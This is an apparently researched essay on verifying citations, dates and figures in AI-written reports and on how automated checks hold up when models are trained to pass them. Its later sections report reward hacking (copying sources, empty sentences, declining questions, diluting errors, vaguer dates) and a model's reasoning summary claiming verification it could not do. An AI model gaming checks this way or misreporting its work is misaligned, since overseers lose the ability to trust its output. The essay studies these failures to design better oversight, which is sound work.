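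Identifiers help because they lead directly to a record. Kim and colleagues found that their simple DOI test worked slightly better on newer references, which more often include a DOI.

### Can language models detect anachronisms?

Even when a model has learned all the relevant dates, it can compare them incorrectly. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) tested this with facts about 43 US presidents. For example, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 whether a particular president could have flown in an aeroplane or used generative AI while in office. They left out cases where a president served between a technology's invention and its first recorded use in the White House.

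The paper reports accuracy of 95.0% to 99.8% on these questions, depending on how many questions the model received at once and how many of the events were possible. However, its table also contains 90.8% and 93.2%. All three rows for batches of ten questions are identical to rows in the table for a different experiment, so someone may have copied them by mistake. Without those rows, the range is 98.2% to 99.8%.

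GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected the possibility that Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore appeared in photographs while in office around 1850, when photography was already in use. It also wrongly accepted that John Quincy Adams could have been photographed in office in the 1820s, before photography was practical, and that George W. Bush and Barack Obama could have used generative AI as president.

One of the answers listed as errors was apparently correct. GPT-4.1 ruled out Ulysses S. Grant using the White House telephone, and the researchers count this as a mistake. But by their own dates, Grant left office in 1877 and the White House had no telephone until 1879.

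The other experiment asked whether two, three or four presidents had all been alive at the same time. A program can answer this with one comparison, by checking that the latest birth did not come after the earliest death. GPT-4.1 found it harder as the groups grew. These are its accuracy rates with six questions at a time:

| Presidents in group | Lifetimes overlapped | Lifetimes did not overlap |
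|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 94.4% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 95.5% |

As a checker, GPT-4.1 would have caught nearly all of the impossible four-person groups but wrongly flagged more than a third of the possible ones.

Newer models would probably do better on the anachronism tests. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran those tests only on GPT-4.1, but they also asked several models to sort presidents by when they held office. GPT-4.1 ordered 36% of ten-name lists correctly and none of those with 30 or more names. GPT-5, at medium or high reasoning effort, ordered every list correctly, including the full list of 43.

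Models can also judge an older document by present-day facts. Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, asked questions about a stated year, then follow-up questions that did not repeat the year. Where the historical and current answers differed, ChatGPT-4 gave the current one 21.5% of the time. The rate was still 16.3% when the researchers replaced its earlier answers with correct ones. A checker with this fault could flag a statement in a 2012 paper that was true at the time.

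## What can pass every check and still be wrong?

Suppose an AI-written report from 2026 states that Fluri and colleagues proved in 2023 that people can trust any model that passes simple consistency checks. The paper exists, the bibliography gives its authors, title and year correctly, and it came out before the report, so the citation would pass existence, metadata and date checks. Only a support check could find that Fluri and colleagues wrote nearly the opposite, warning that even improved future models would not deserve absolute trust just for passing such checks.

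AI research tools often make this kind of error. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 language models search the web and write cited reports on a set of 130 research questions. A program tested whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are four of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
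|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The models' citations supported their claims less often as the models searched more. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of its citations supported its claims. With 150 calls, only 17% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. More than 92% of the links worked at every setting, so a link check would not have revealed the decline.

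These figures may overstate the problem. The judge failed any citation it was uncertain about, and the program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. Some of those sentences may have been the model's own comments rather than claims attributed to the source.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real works in three models' answers to biomedical questions. A language model judged that 37.4% of the cited works supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% did not support it. A second model judged that 10.6% did not support it. Both read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

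One possible cause is that a model can choose a citation separately from where it got the statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss that found this separation inside a model that retrieves documents before answering. So a well-formed citation is not evidence that the statement came from the cited passage.

### Aaron Tay's test of 100 references

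Academic search tools now rarely cite invented papers, but they still make unsupported claims. In 2026 Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, collected 50 references from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. A checking service confidently matched 93 of the 100 to real works, although 14 of those had minor metadata errors. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay looked them up and found that they were all real.

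The seven had faults such as missing DOIs, wrong first authors and titles from another version of the work. One title had "Unseen" instead of "Cite Unseen". Tay calls the test small and informal. With no invented papers in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The tools avoid inventing papers because the language model does not write the references. Tay describes a typical design:

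1. The tool retrieves real records from an index and labels them R1, R2 and so on.
2. The model writes its answer using only these labels.
3. Ordinary software rejects any label that does not match a retrieved record.
4. The software replaces the remaining labels with full references.

This prevents the model from making up a title or an author, but any mistakes in the index carry over into the bibliography. The software also cannot detect whether the model has exaggerated what R1 found or cited R1 for a statement that came from R2. Tay did not measure how often these errors happened. Since nearly every reference from such a tool will pass an existence check, passing is hardly any evidence about the claims.

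### Sneaked references

A metadata check relies on the published record, which someone may have falsified. A sneaked reference, for example, appears in a publication's registered metadata but not in the publication itself. Readers won't see it, but it still raises the citation count of the work it points to.

Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, found at least 80,205 sneaked references in the Crossref records of 2,782 articles from one journal, all citing that same journal. The investigation began when someone noticed that an article from April 2024 had 237 citations three months later. Another article had received 6,059 sneaked references.

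Date checks found nothing wrong. For each reference, the researchers compared the dates on which Crossref had created the citing and cited records, and the citing record was never the older one. The gaps were often short, with a median of 73 days, but that is not a contradiction. The references would also have passed an existence check, since the cited articles were real.

Comparing the reference list registered with Crossref against the article's own text exposes sneaked references. The researchers did this with two programs. One found the last reference in the PDF and treated everything after it in the Crossref list as sneaked, with some corrections for extraction errors. The other searched the whole PDF for each registered reference and flagged it if the closest passage was less than 60% similar. Their totals differed by 0.9%. Comparing only the lengths of the two lists overestimated the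 number of sneaked references by 7%, because the software that extracted references from the PDFs missed some.

The researchers also tried the length comparison on 47 million publications. About 4.2 million had noticeably fewer references in the extracted list than in Crossref, but the researchers could not reliably separate sneaked references from other causes, such as references placed in a supplementary file.

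A mismatch does not prove fraud either. A dentistry journal had registered exactly 155 references for every article, apparently because each new list overwrote only the start of an old one. For the 80,205, the data alone did not show whether anyone had acted deliberately. Crossref concluded from the publisher's replies that someone had intended to manipulate citations, and began revoking the publisher's membership.

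### False results that agree with each other

Checking a paper against itself cannot expose an error that is carried through consistently. Suppose a team tests a model on 200 questions in three groups. The model gets 31 of the first group right, but someone types 41. A spreadsheet then calculates the total and the percentage from the 41, so all the figures agree.

| Group | Questions | Correct answers, as measured | Correct answers, as reported |
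|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 31 | 41 |
| B | 70 | 42 | 42 |
| C | 80 | 47 | 47 |
| Total | 200 | 120 (60%) | 130 (65%) |

The paper prints only the last column, and its abstract and conclusion both give an accuracy of 65%. The total matches its parts, the percentage matches the total, and the abstract matches the table. The checks would also pass if the team had invented 41, 42 and 47 without running the test, so they give the same result for a typing error, an invention and an honest result of 130.

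A checker needs the record of the model's answers to find the error. Even then, finding the reported number somewhere in the files is not enough. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from papers written by AI agents. Among the numbers without proper support, about four in five appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

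In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, not a result. A checker therefore has to establish which run produced a number and what the number measured.

### What consistency checks can find

Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions in the answers of AI systems in three areas.

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When there are no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. In a test of 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.5 in about 0.09% of them. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random testing did. Passing a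 consistency check is therefore stronger evidence when the tester has searched harder for contradictions.

The second area was forecasting, where they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 related questions about future events. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, for example, and rewording a question should not change the answer. In the third area, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse.

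Leela still beats every human player despite these contradictions, so they do not prove that a system is generally poor. A system can also be bad without contradicting itself. For example, a program that refused everyone bail would pass the test on criminal records perfectly.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to consider each question together with its opposite. This worked for opposites but not for the other rules. These are the shares of tests with a large contradiction:

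| Rule | Original instructions | With the opposite question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording does not change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities agree (Bayes' rule) | 58.8% | 68.6% |

They call the change in the second row slight and the change in the third not significant. The results provide no evidence that fixing one kind of contradiction fixes the others.

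### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Later studies used questions with known outcomes to compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

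*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applied ten consistency rules to forecasters built from eight language models. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency.

Some rules were more informative than others. One of the best was that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.92 with the Brier score. For the rule about opposites, the correlation was at least 0.60 on one set of questions but negative on the other. A forecaster can also satisfy that rule by answering 50% to everything.

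Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked all the rules of probability at once using a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. It states that a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can place bets against it that make a profit whatever happens. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next and 81.67% for the two combined. The separate chances add up to only 78.33%. At prices matching these probabilities, someone could buy a bet paying one dollar on each range, sell one on the combination and make about three cents regardless of the return.

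Andrews and Sarkar point out that forecasts can be coherent without being accurate. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Still, across 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by accuracy largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91.

Removing contradictions from forecasts does not always make them more accurate, so consistency may not itself cause accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to fit particular consistency rules and found no reliable improvement in accuracy. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a similar adjustment raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on pairs of opposite statements but lowered it by 3.3 points on pairs with the same meaning.

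*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) explains why forecasts can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first. The smallest adjustment that removes the contradiction sets both forecasts to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the adjustment makes it wrong.

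They compared several ways of correcting forecasts by GPT-5.1:

| Method | Reduction in contradictions | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 reconciles its own forecasts | 100% | 4.0% worse |
| Smallest numerical adjustment | 100% | 2.8% better |
| Trained model that reads the reasoning behind each forecast | 83–86% | 9.3% better |
| Same, but not trained for consistency | 37–52% | 9.7% better |
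| Same as the third row, but without the reasoning | 79–82% | 2.7% better |

The first method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The third and fourth were about equally accurate, although one left far more contradictions than the other. Most of the improvement came from the evidence and reasoning behind the forecasts, and hardly any from training the model to be consistent.

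### When does passing count as evidence?

One could reply that passing many independent checks is still evidence, even if it is not proof. This is correct when true claims are more likely to pass than false ones. Let t be the chance that a true claim passes a check and f the chance that a false one does. If the checks are independent, then after a claim passes all of them

new odds = old odds × (t₁ ÷ f₁) × (t₂ ÷ f₂) × …

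Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and it passes five independent checks, each of which passes 95% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Each pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.9, so five passes multiply them by about 25, and the claim is now 96% likely to be true. But if all five checks repeat the same test, the last four add nothing, and the claim is only 66% likely to be true.

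Even the first pass would add nothing for the table with 41 correct answers in group A. A spreadsheet adds up false numbers as correctly as true ones, so t and f are equal. The reply is stronger for the forecasters, which answered each question separately and had many chances to contradict themselves. But the correlations compare whole models, so they do not show which of a model's forecasts are right, and they could weaken if developers train models to pass the checks.

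Checks are not independent if a single mistake can make a false claim pass several of them. This often happens when databases share their data. For the article with 6,059 sneaked references, OpenAlex listed about 1,800 citations and another index, Dimensions, listed about 1,700. Both indexes use data from Crossref, where the false references were, so the similar figures are not independent confirmation of each other.

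Repeated citations of an invented paper can also look like confirmation. Samsonau notes that *GhostCite* found the same fabricated reference in 16 papers. If the authors copied it from one another or got it from similar language models, those 16 citations are not independent confirmations.

*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) traces a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to a document, it may create an entry from the reference itself, which other authors can then find and cite. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed, but the web page it gave as its source only cited the paper. Some of the citing papers were apparently from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so people probably started the error.

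A checker that consulted Google Scholar, the web page and the 43 citing papers would have found 45 apparent confirmations but not the paper itself. Searching the journal where it supposedly appeared would have been a more independent test.

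## Do the checks keep working when the model aims to pass them?

A checker's detection rate depends on which mistakes the text contains, and a model that adapts to the checker may start making different ones. How far the model can adapt depends on whether people use the checker to filter finished text, let the model revise flagged passages, or reward the model during training for passing.

### Filtering finished text

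Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 references and 20% of them are false. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | False | Correct | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Rejected | 180 | 40 | 220 | 82% |
| Kept | 20 | 760 | 780 | 2.6% |

Filtering makes the list much more reliable, though it also removes 40 correct references. The check missed every false reference still on the list, so if it follows fixed rules, running it again will pass all 780 remaining references. Its detection rate drops from 90% on the original list to zero on the filtered one.

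The calculation also assumes that the system keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose 180 of the false references had invented titles, which the check always catches, and the other 20 had real titles with invented authors, which it always misses. The developers then train the system to pass the check. The system learns to replace half of the 180 references with correct ones, and the other half with references that have real titles and invented authors.

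| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False references produced | 200 | 110 |
| Share of all references that pass | 78% | 96% |
| Share of passing references that are false | 2.6% | 11.5% |

The system now produces fewer false references and passes more often, yet the filtered list contains over four times the share of errors.

### Revising after a flag

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) let three models check the links in their own answers to 435 questions written by experts. The tool the models used tests whether a web page opens. If the page is missing, the tool searches the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for an old copy and labels the link as probably hallucinated if it finds none. The models could replace bad links over several rounds.

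| Model | Broken links without tool | Broken links with tool | Links per question without tool | Links per question with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 46.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 28.3 | 18.4 |

The link counts without the tool come from a separate experiment on the larger set that the 435 questions came from, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that GPT-5.1 achieved its low rate partly by citing far fewer pages.

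The rates also exclude links that the tool could not classify, often because a website blocked it. These made up 10% to 20% of the final links. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of them in an automated browser and found that 89% worked or were only blocked. If the other 11% were broken, they would add about two percentage points to GPT-5.1's rate of 0.6%. Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were hallucinated. They define hallucinated links as a subset of broken links, so the 0.6% and 1.8% figures cannot both be right.

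A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still broken, including 48 hallucinated ones that remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

Like any link check, the tool cannot tell whether a page supports the claim, so the new links may still be poor evidence.

### Does a model that describes checking give better references?

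A model can also check its references before answering, without any outside tool. In an October 2026 study, Mobini and colleagues had GPT-5.5, without search, suggest 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. A reference counted as verified if an index held a work with a very similar title, the same surname for the first author and a broadly similar author list.

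The average share of verified references rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, and the share of references with correct metadata rose from 61.5% to 71.7%. Higher effort may help the model remember details, or it may lead the model to choose better-known papers, which are easier to find in an index.

The summaries of the model's reasoning also grew, from a median of 74 words to 248, and described more checking. But at each level of effort, summaries that described more checking did not consistently accompany better references. At high effort, the researchers compared the roughly 100 papers with the lowest verification rates and the 136 papers for which every reference was verified. GPT-5.5 scored the summaries from 1 (no sign of the behaviour) to 5 (repeated signs):

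| Behaviour described in the summary | Lowest verification rates (average 52.5%) | All references verified |
|---|---|---|
| Caution about accuracy | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| Checking that references exist | 2.67 | 2.48 |
| Checking authors, titles and other details | 2.87 | 2.96 |
| Checking that references are not too late | 1.67 | 1.84 |

Obscure topics may produce both more caution and worse references, which could hide a real benefit. The summaries also leave out some of the model's reasoning. Even so, a statement about checking is poor evidence that the model checked anything usefully. One high-effort summary included the words "I'll verify the titles and page numbers", although the model could check them only against its own memory.

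### Rewarding source support

Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a check. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs of reward hacking in published open models. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7% on 900 questions. A third of the questions had no correct citation by design, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. A scorer based only on surface features of the citations rated the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.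 Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The study did not change any reward, and the models may have been following instructions to give sources.

Experiments that do change the reward give clearer evidence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages. The reward was the share of sentences that a checker judged the passages to support. A sentence copied from a passage almost always passes, and the model learned to copy:

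| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions declined | Expected answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

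Each penalty reduced copying but led to more refusals and empty sentences. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

The researchers then redesigned the reward. A sentence now earned credit only if the passages supported it, the model had not copied it, and it said more than the question. Each sentence also got its own score instead of sharing one with the whole answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, according to a judge that played no part in training. The number of such sentences that were supported rose by 46%. Human annotators found a smaller improvement for one of the models, with the share of unsupported sentences falling from 33.2% to 24.8%.

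Some loopholes remain. The copying test matches only words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. The trained models also declined fewer questions, and they answered some whose answers were not in the passages.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained a model to write research reports. During training, a language model compared the reports and wrote new scoring criteria, which could penalise tricks such as copying retrieved text to make citations look more precise. The model being trained also received a separate reward for citations that supported its claims. On a test of scientific reports in which citation quality matters, the score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. But continuing a training run with and without the citation reward gave similar results, so that reward may have contributed little.

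### Rewarding accurate claims

A reward for accuracy can teach a model to make fewer claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between its answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. In long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the model mostly dropped claims that were wrong: the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

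The model also learned to answer "I don't know", which it did for 55% of the questions in one test. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Since "I don't know" never contradicts a web page, a model could earn the full reward by never answering. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages this. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the answers became short and uninformative.

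Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are true creates another loophole, because the model can dilute its mistakes. If two of an answer's ten claims are wrong, adding ten obvious truths cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% without correcting anything. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, identifies this problem and gives less weight to low-value statements.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested several combinations of rewards on Llama-3.1-8B. (The two papers have different first authors named Chen.) The full reward is

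F ÷ (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that a checker finds support for. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The three parts reward accuracy, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two.

| Parts of the reward used | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
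|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

Rewarding a model for accuracy and detail, but not relevance, produced the highest share of supported claims but the least useful answers. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance largely solved the problem, although the evidence for this comes from another language model, GPT-4o, not people.

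A citation reward could similarly favour famous papers that are easy to verify over obscure ones that fit the claim better. It could also encourage a model to add citations that readers don't need. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains AI peer reviewers, penalises reviews with more than 3.5 citations per source to prevent this.

### Rewarding the right citation

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, trained a small model to identify a citation that had been removed from a published passage. The model could search the index Semantic Scholar, and received a reward of 1 if it selected the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise. After training on 350 passages, its accuracy on 299 passages from later papers rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. None of the papers cited in the test passages had appeared in the training data.

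The model could select only papers from the index, so it could not invent one, and neither could the search tools that Tay tested. After training, about 40% of its choices were still not the paper the author had cited. Some of these may have been reasonable alternatives, which the reward counts as wrong.

### Rewarding consistent dates

No experiment seems to have rewarded a model for keeping the dates in its references or reports consistent. The closest is *Time-R1* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model on news stories. In one task, the model had to date two events and state the number of months between them. For gaps of up to two years, *Time-R1* multiplied the reward for accuracy by e^(−0.1d), where d is the difference in months between the stated gap and the gap implied by the dates. For example, if the model dated the events to January 2020 and March 2021, which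 are 14 months apart, but stated a gap of 10 months, it would lose about a third of that reward.

In another task, the model had to put three events in order. Liu and colleagues cut the reward for accuracy by 80% if the model gave all three the same date, to discourage it from avoiding the task. The model's average score across all tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.65, out of a maximum of 1.1. But most of the reward depended on being close to the true dates, so the result does not show what a consistency reward would achieve alone. *Memory-T1* (2025) also uses dates in a reward, but for finding the right past conversation, not for checking references.

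A model rewarded for avoiding date conflicts could easily cheat. It could write "2025" instead of "September 2025", because vague dates rarely conflict, or give an invented reference an earlier year. When Zhao, Tang and Qian told models to cite only work from a range of years, nearly all the references fell within that range, but fewer of them were real.

### Which checks are hardest to pass without being right?

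Pham and colleagues suggest asking what a model could earn from a reward without doing what the reward is meant to teach. For the common checks, the answers are:

| Check | How a model could pass without being right |
|---|---|
| The text contains citations | Invent them |
| Links open | Link to any working page |
| The cited work exists | Cite a real but irrelevant work |
| The first author is correct | Invent the co-authors |
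| Dates are in order | Use earlier or vaguer dates |
| Totals match their parts | Calculate the total from false numbers |
| Sources support the sentences | Copy the source or say something trivial |

Checking only the first author misses a common error. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to get the first author right and invent the rest. For five models from 2026, 35.3% of responses contained an invented reference, only 31.8% got every tested detail right, and the remaining third named a real paper but got something wrong. A check of every author is therefore much harder to pass by guessing than a check of the first.

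A model can most easily cheat checks that compare a text only with itself, because it controls both sides of the comparison. It cannot change what a publisher has registered or what a source says. To match a complete record, it must cite a real publication, and to pass a support check, it must cite one that is also relevant. The check by Choi and colleagues, in which the model has to find one particular paper without seeing the answer, is probably the hardest to cheat in these experiments. But it only works where someone has already recorded a correct citation.

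Even a strong check can reward a model for making no claims, since an answer with no claims can't contain an unsupported one. The reward therefore also needs to measure whether the answer covers the question.

### Held-out checks and random audits

A held-out check, which developers keep out of training, can reveal whether a model has learned to exploit the quirks of the training checker. It must measure something different from the training checker to find other loopholes. Other support checkers and human annotators also approved copied sentences more often than sentences the models wrote themselves, so replacing one support checker with another would not have exposed the copying that Pham and colleagues found. They detected it by measuring copied text, length and missing answers.

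Human auditors have to examine references that passed the check, not only those it flagged. In the invented example, the check flags about 45 of the 1,000 references after training, and all of those references are correct. A reviewer who looked only at flagged references would find no false ones and might conclude that the system had stopped producing them. A random sample of 100 references that passed would contain 11 or 12 false ones on average, compared with two or three before training.

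A sample of 100 can detect a change that large but not a rare fault. If 0.14% of references were fabricated, as in İlter's audit, the sample would usually contain none. The auditors also have to do more than repeat the automatic check, such as open each source and read the relevant passage.

Audits can also show that the checker has changed. Naboulsi used a language model that searched the web to judge citations, and found during the study that the model had become worse at confirming real works. Rechecking a sample showed that these errors had inflated the fabrication rates.

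Developers can weaken a held-out check without training on it. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the best held-out score, they may be choosing the version whose mistakes the check is worst at detecting. They would need a fresh check or a new human audit to tell whether this had happened.

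## How should the checks be used in automated oversight?

Suppose that the invented paragraph about 120 AI-written reports, with its three faults, comes from a longer report with 50 references, written by an AI research agent (a system that plans and carries out research with little supervision). A practical check could have five steps:

1. Software extracts the references, dates and numbers, and keeps the sentence each one came from. It reads the agent's bibliography file instead of a PDF, to avoid the extraction errors behind İlter's phantom citations.
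2. Fixed rules compare the report with itself. They find the date conflict and the wrong total.
3. The software looks up all 50 references in several indexes. It confirms 43, including Osei's paper, and finds the title cited to Harlan and Voss under other authors and another year. Five references have no match, and one lookup fails.
4. A language model searches the web for the remaining six. It finds five of them, including a week-old preprint and a book whose title the agent had translated into English.
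5. A person receives the four remaining problems, with the evidence for each, and decides what to do.

The person might see this:

| Flag | Evidence | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Osei (September 2026) | The report gives March 2026 as its completion date | Only the data collection ended in March |
| Harlan and Voss (2021) | Indexes list the title under Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) | Another work has the same title |
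| 77 faulty reports | The figures in Table 1 add up to 67 | Table 1 leaves out ten reports |
| A reference with no match | Every search ran and found nothing | No index covers the venue |

The first two steps take almost no compute because they don't need an index or a language model. Kim and colleagues found that a few quick rules like these raised detection by about five percentage points overall, and by 18 points for the easiest errors.

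### What a missing record means

The third step needs a rule for references that some indexes have and others lack. In HALLMARK, flagging every reference missing from at least one of three indexes gave a false positive rate of 73%. Flagging only those missing from all three cut the rate to 5%, but failed to catch three-quarters of the faulty references.

Automated oversight should look for contradictions as well as absences. Every index has the title in the Harlan and Voss citation, so it passes the absence rule, but its listed authors don't match the record. Kim and colleagues' own program, bibtex-updater, combines the two tests. If only one index lacks a reference, the checker should leave it undecided.

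A failed lookup should also be left undecided. During Kim and colleagues' tests, Semantic Scholar rejected their access key on every request, and OpenAlex had started requiring a key earlier that year. A checker that treats a refused request as "no record found" would make false accusations whenever its key expired.

### Why the language model comes later

Kim and colleagues combined GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater in several ways, and the results depended heavily on which of the two made the decision:

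| Arrangement | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 decides when to use bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.1 judges every reference after reading bibtex-updater's result | 84.3% | 14.4% |
| bibtex-updater decides clear cases, GPT-5.1 judges the rest | 97.4% | 3.9% |

The last arrangement works best because GPT-5.1 never sees most of the correct references, so it has no chance to reject them.

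The fixed rules should also determine which cases are uncertain, because a model's stated confidence can be useless for this. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gave a median confidence of 95%, whether they were right or wrong. Asking a second model may not help much either. Both models were wrong on the same 274 of 1,119 references, mostly because they rejected correct ones.

In uncertain cases, the model should search for the work and return a link or a quotation, because its memory is unreliable for papers published after its training cutoff. Kim and colleagues consider none of the tools they tested reliable for papers from the past 12 months without a reminder about the cutoff, and that reminder had drawbacks for most models.

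### How good is the two-stage system?

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of GPT-5.1, the two-stage system reached a detection rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%. Kim and colleagues call this an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark's error types. The program's tests partly match those error types, so it may do worse on errors nobody anticipated. On the second public test set, which has the same error types, the detection rate was again 99.0%, but the false positive rate rose to 5.8%.

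Another reason for caution is that the 99.0% figure counts 84 undecided references as flags. Of the 1,119 references in the main test, bibtex-updater accepted 498, flagged 384 and passed 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 151, cleared two and left 84 undecided.

The language model made almost no difference to the result. Flagging all 237 without using it would have produced 621 flags instead of 619, with a detection rate of about 99% and a false positive rate of about 4%. This would have worked because at least 216 of the 237 were faulty.

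A normal bibliography would give the model a very different mix of uncertain cases than the benchmark did. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 references are faulty and bibtex-updater passes the same shares of faulty and correct references to the model as in the test. The model would then receive about 75 faulty references and up to 400 correct ones, so its main task would be to clear correct references, which the benchmark hardly tested.

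The benchmark's correct references were also unusually easy to confirm, because Kim and colleagues kept only those whose titles appeared in at least two databases. Real reports cite theses, technical reports and workshop papers that may not be in any database.

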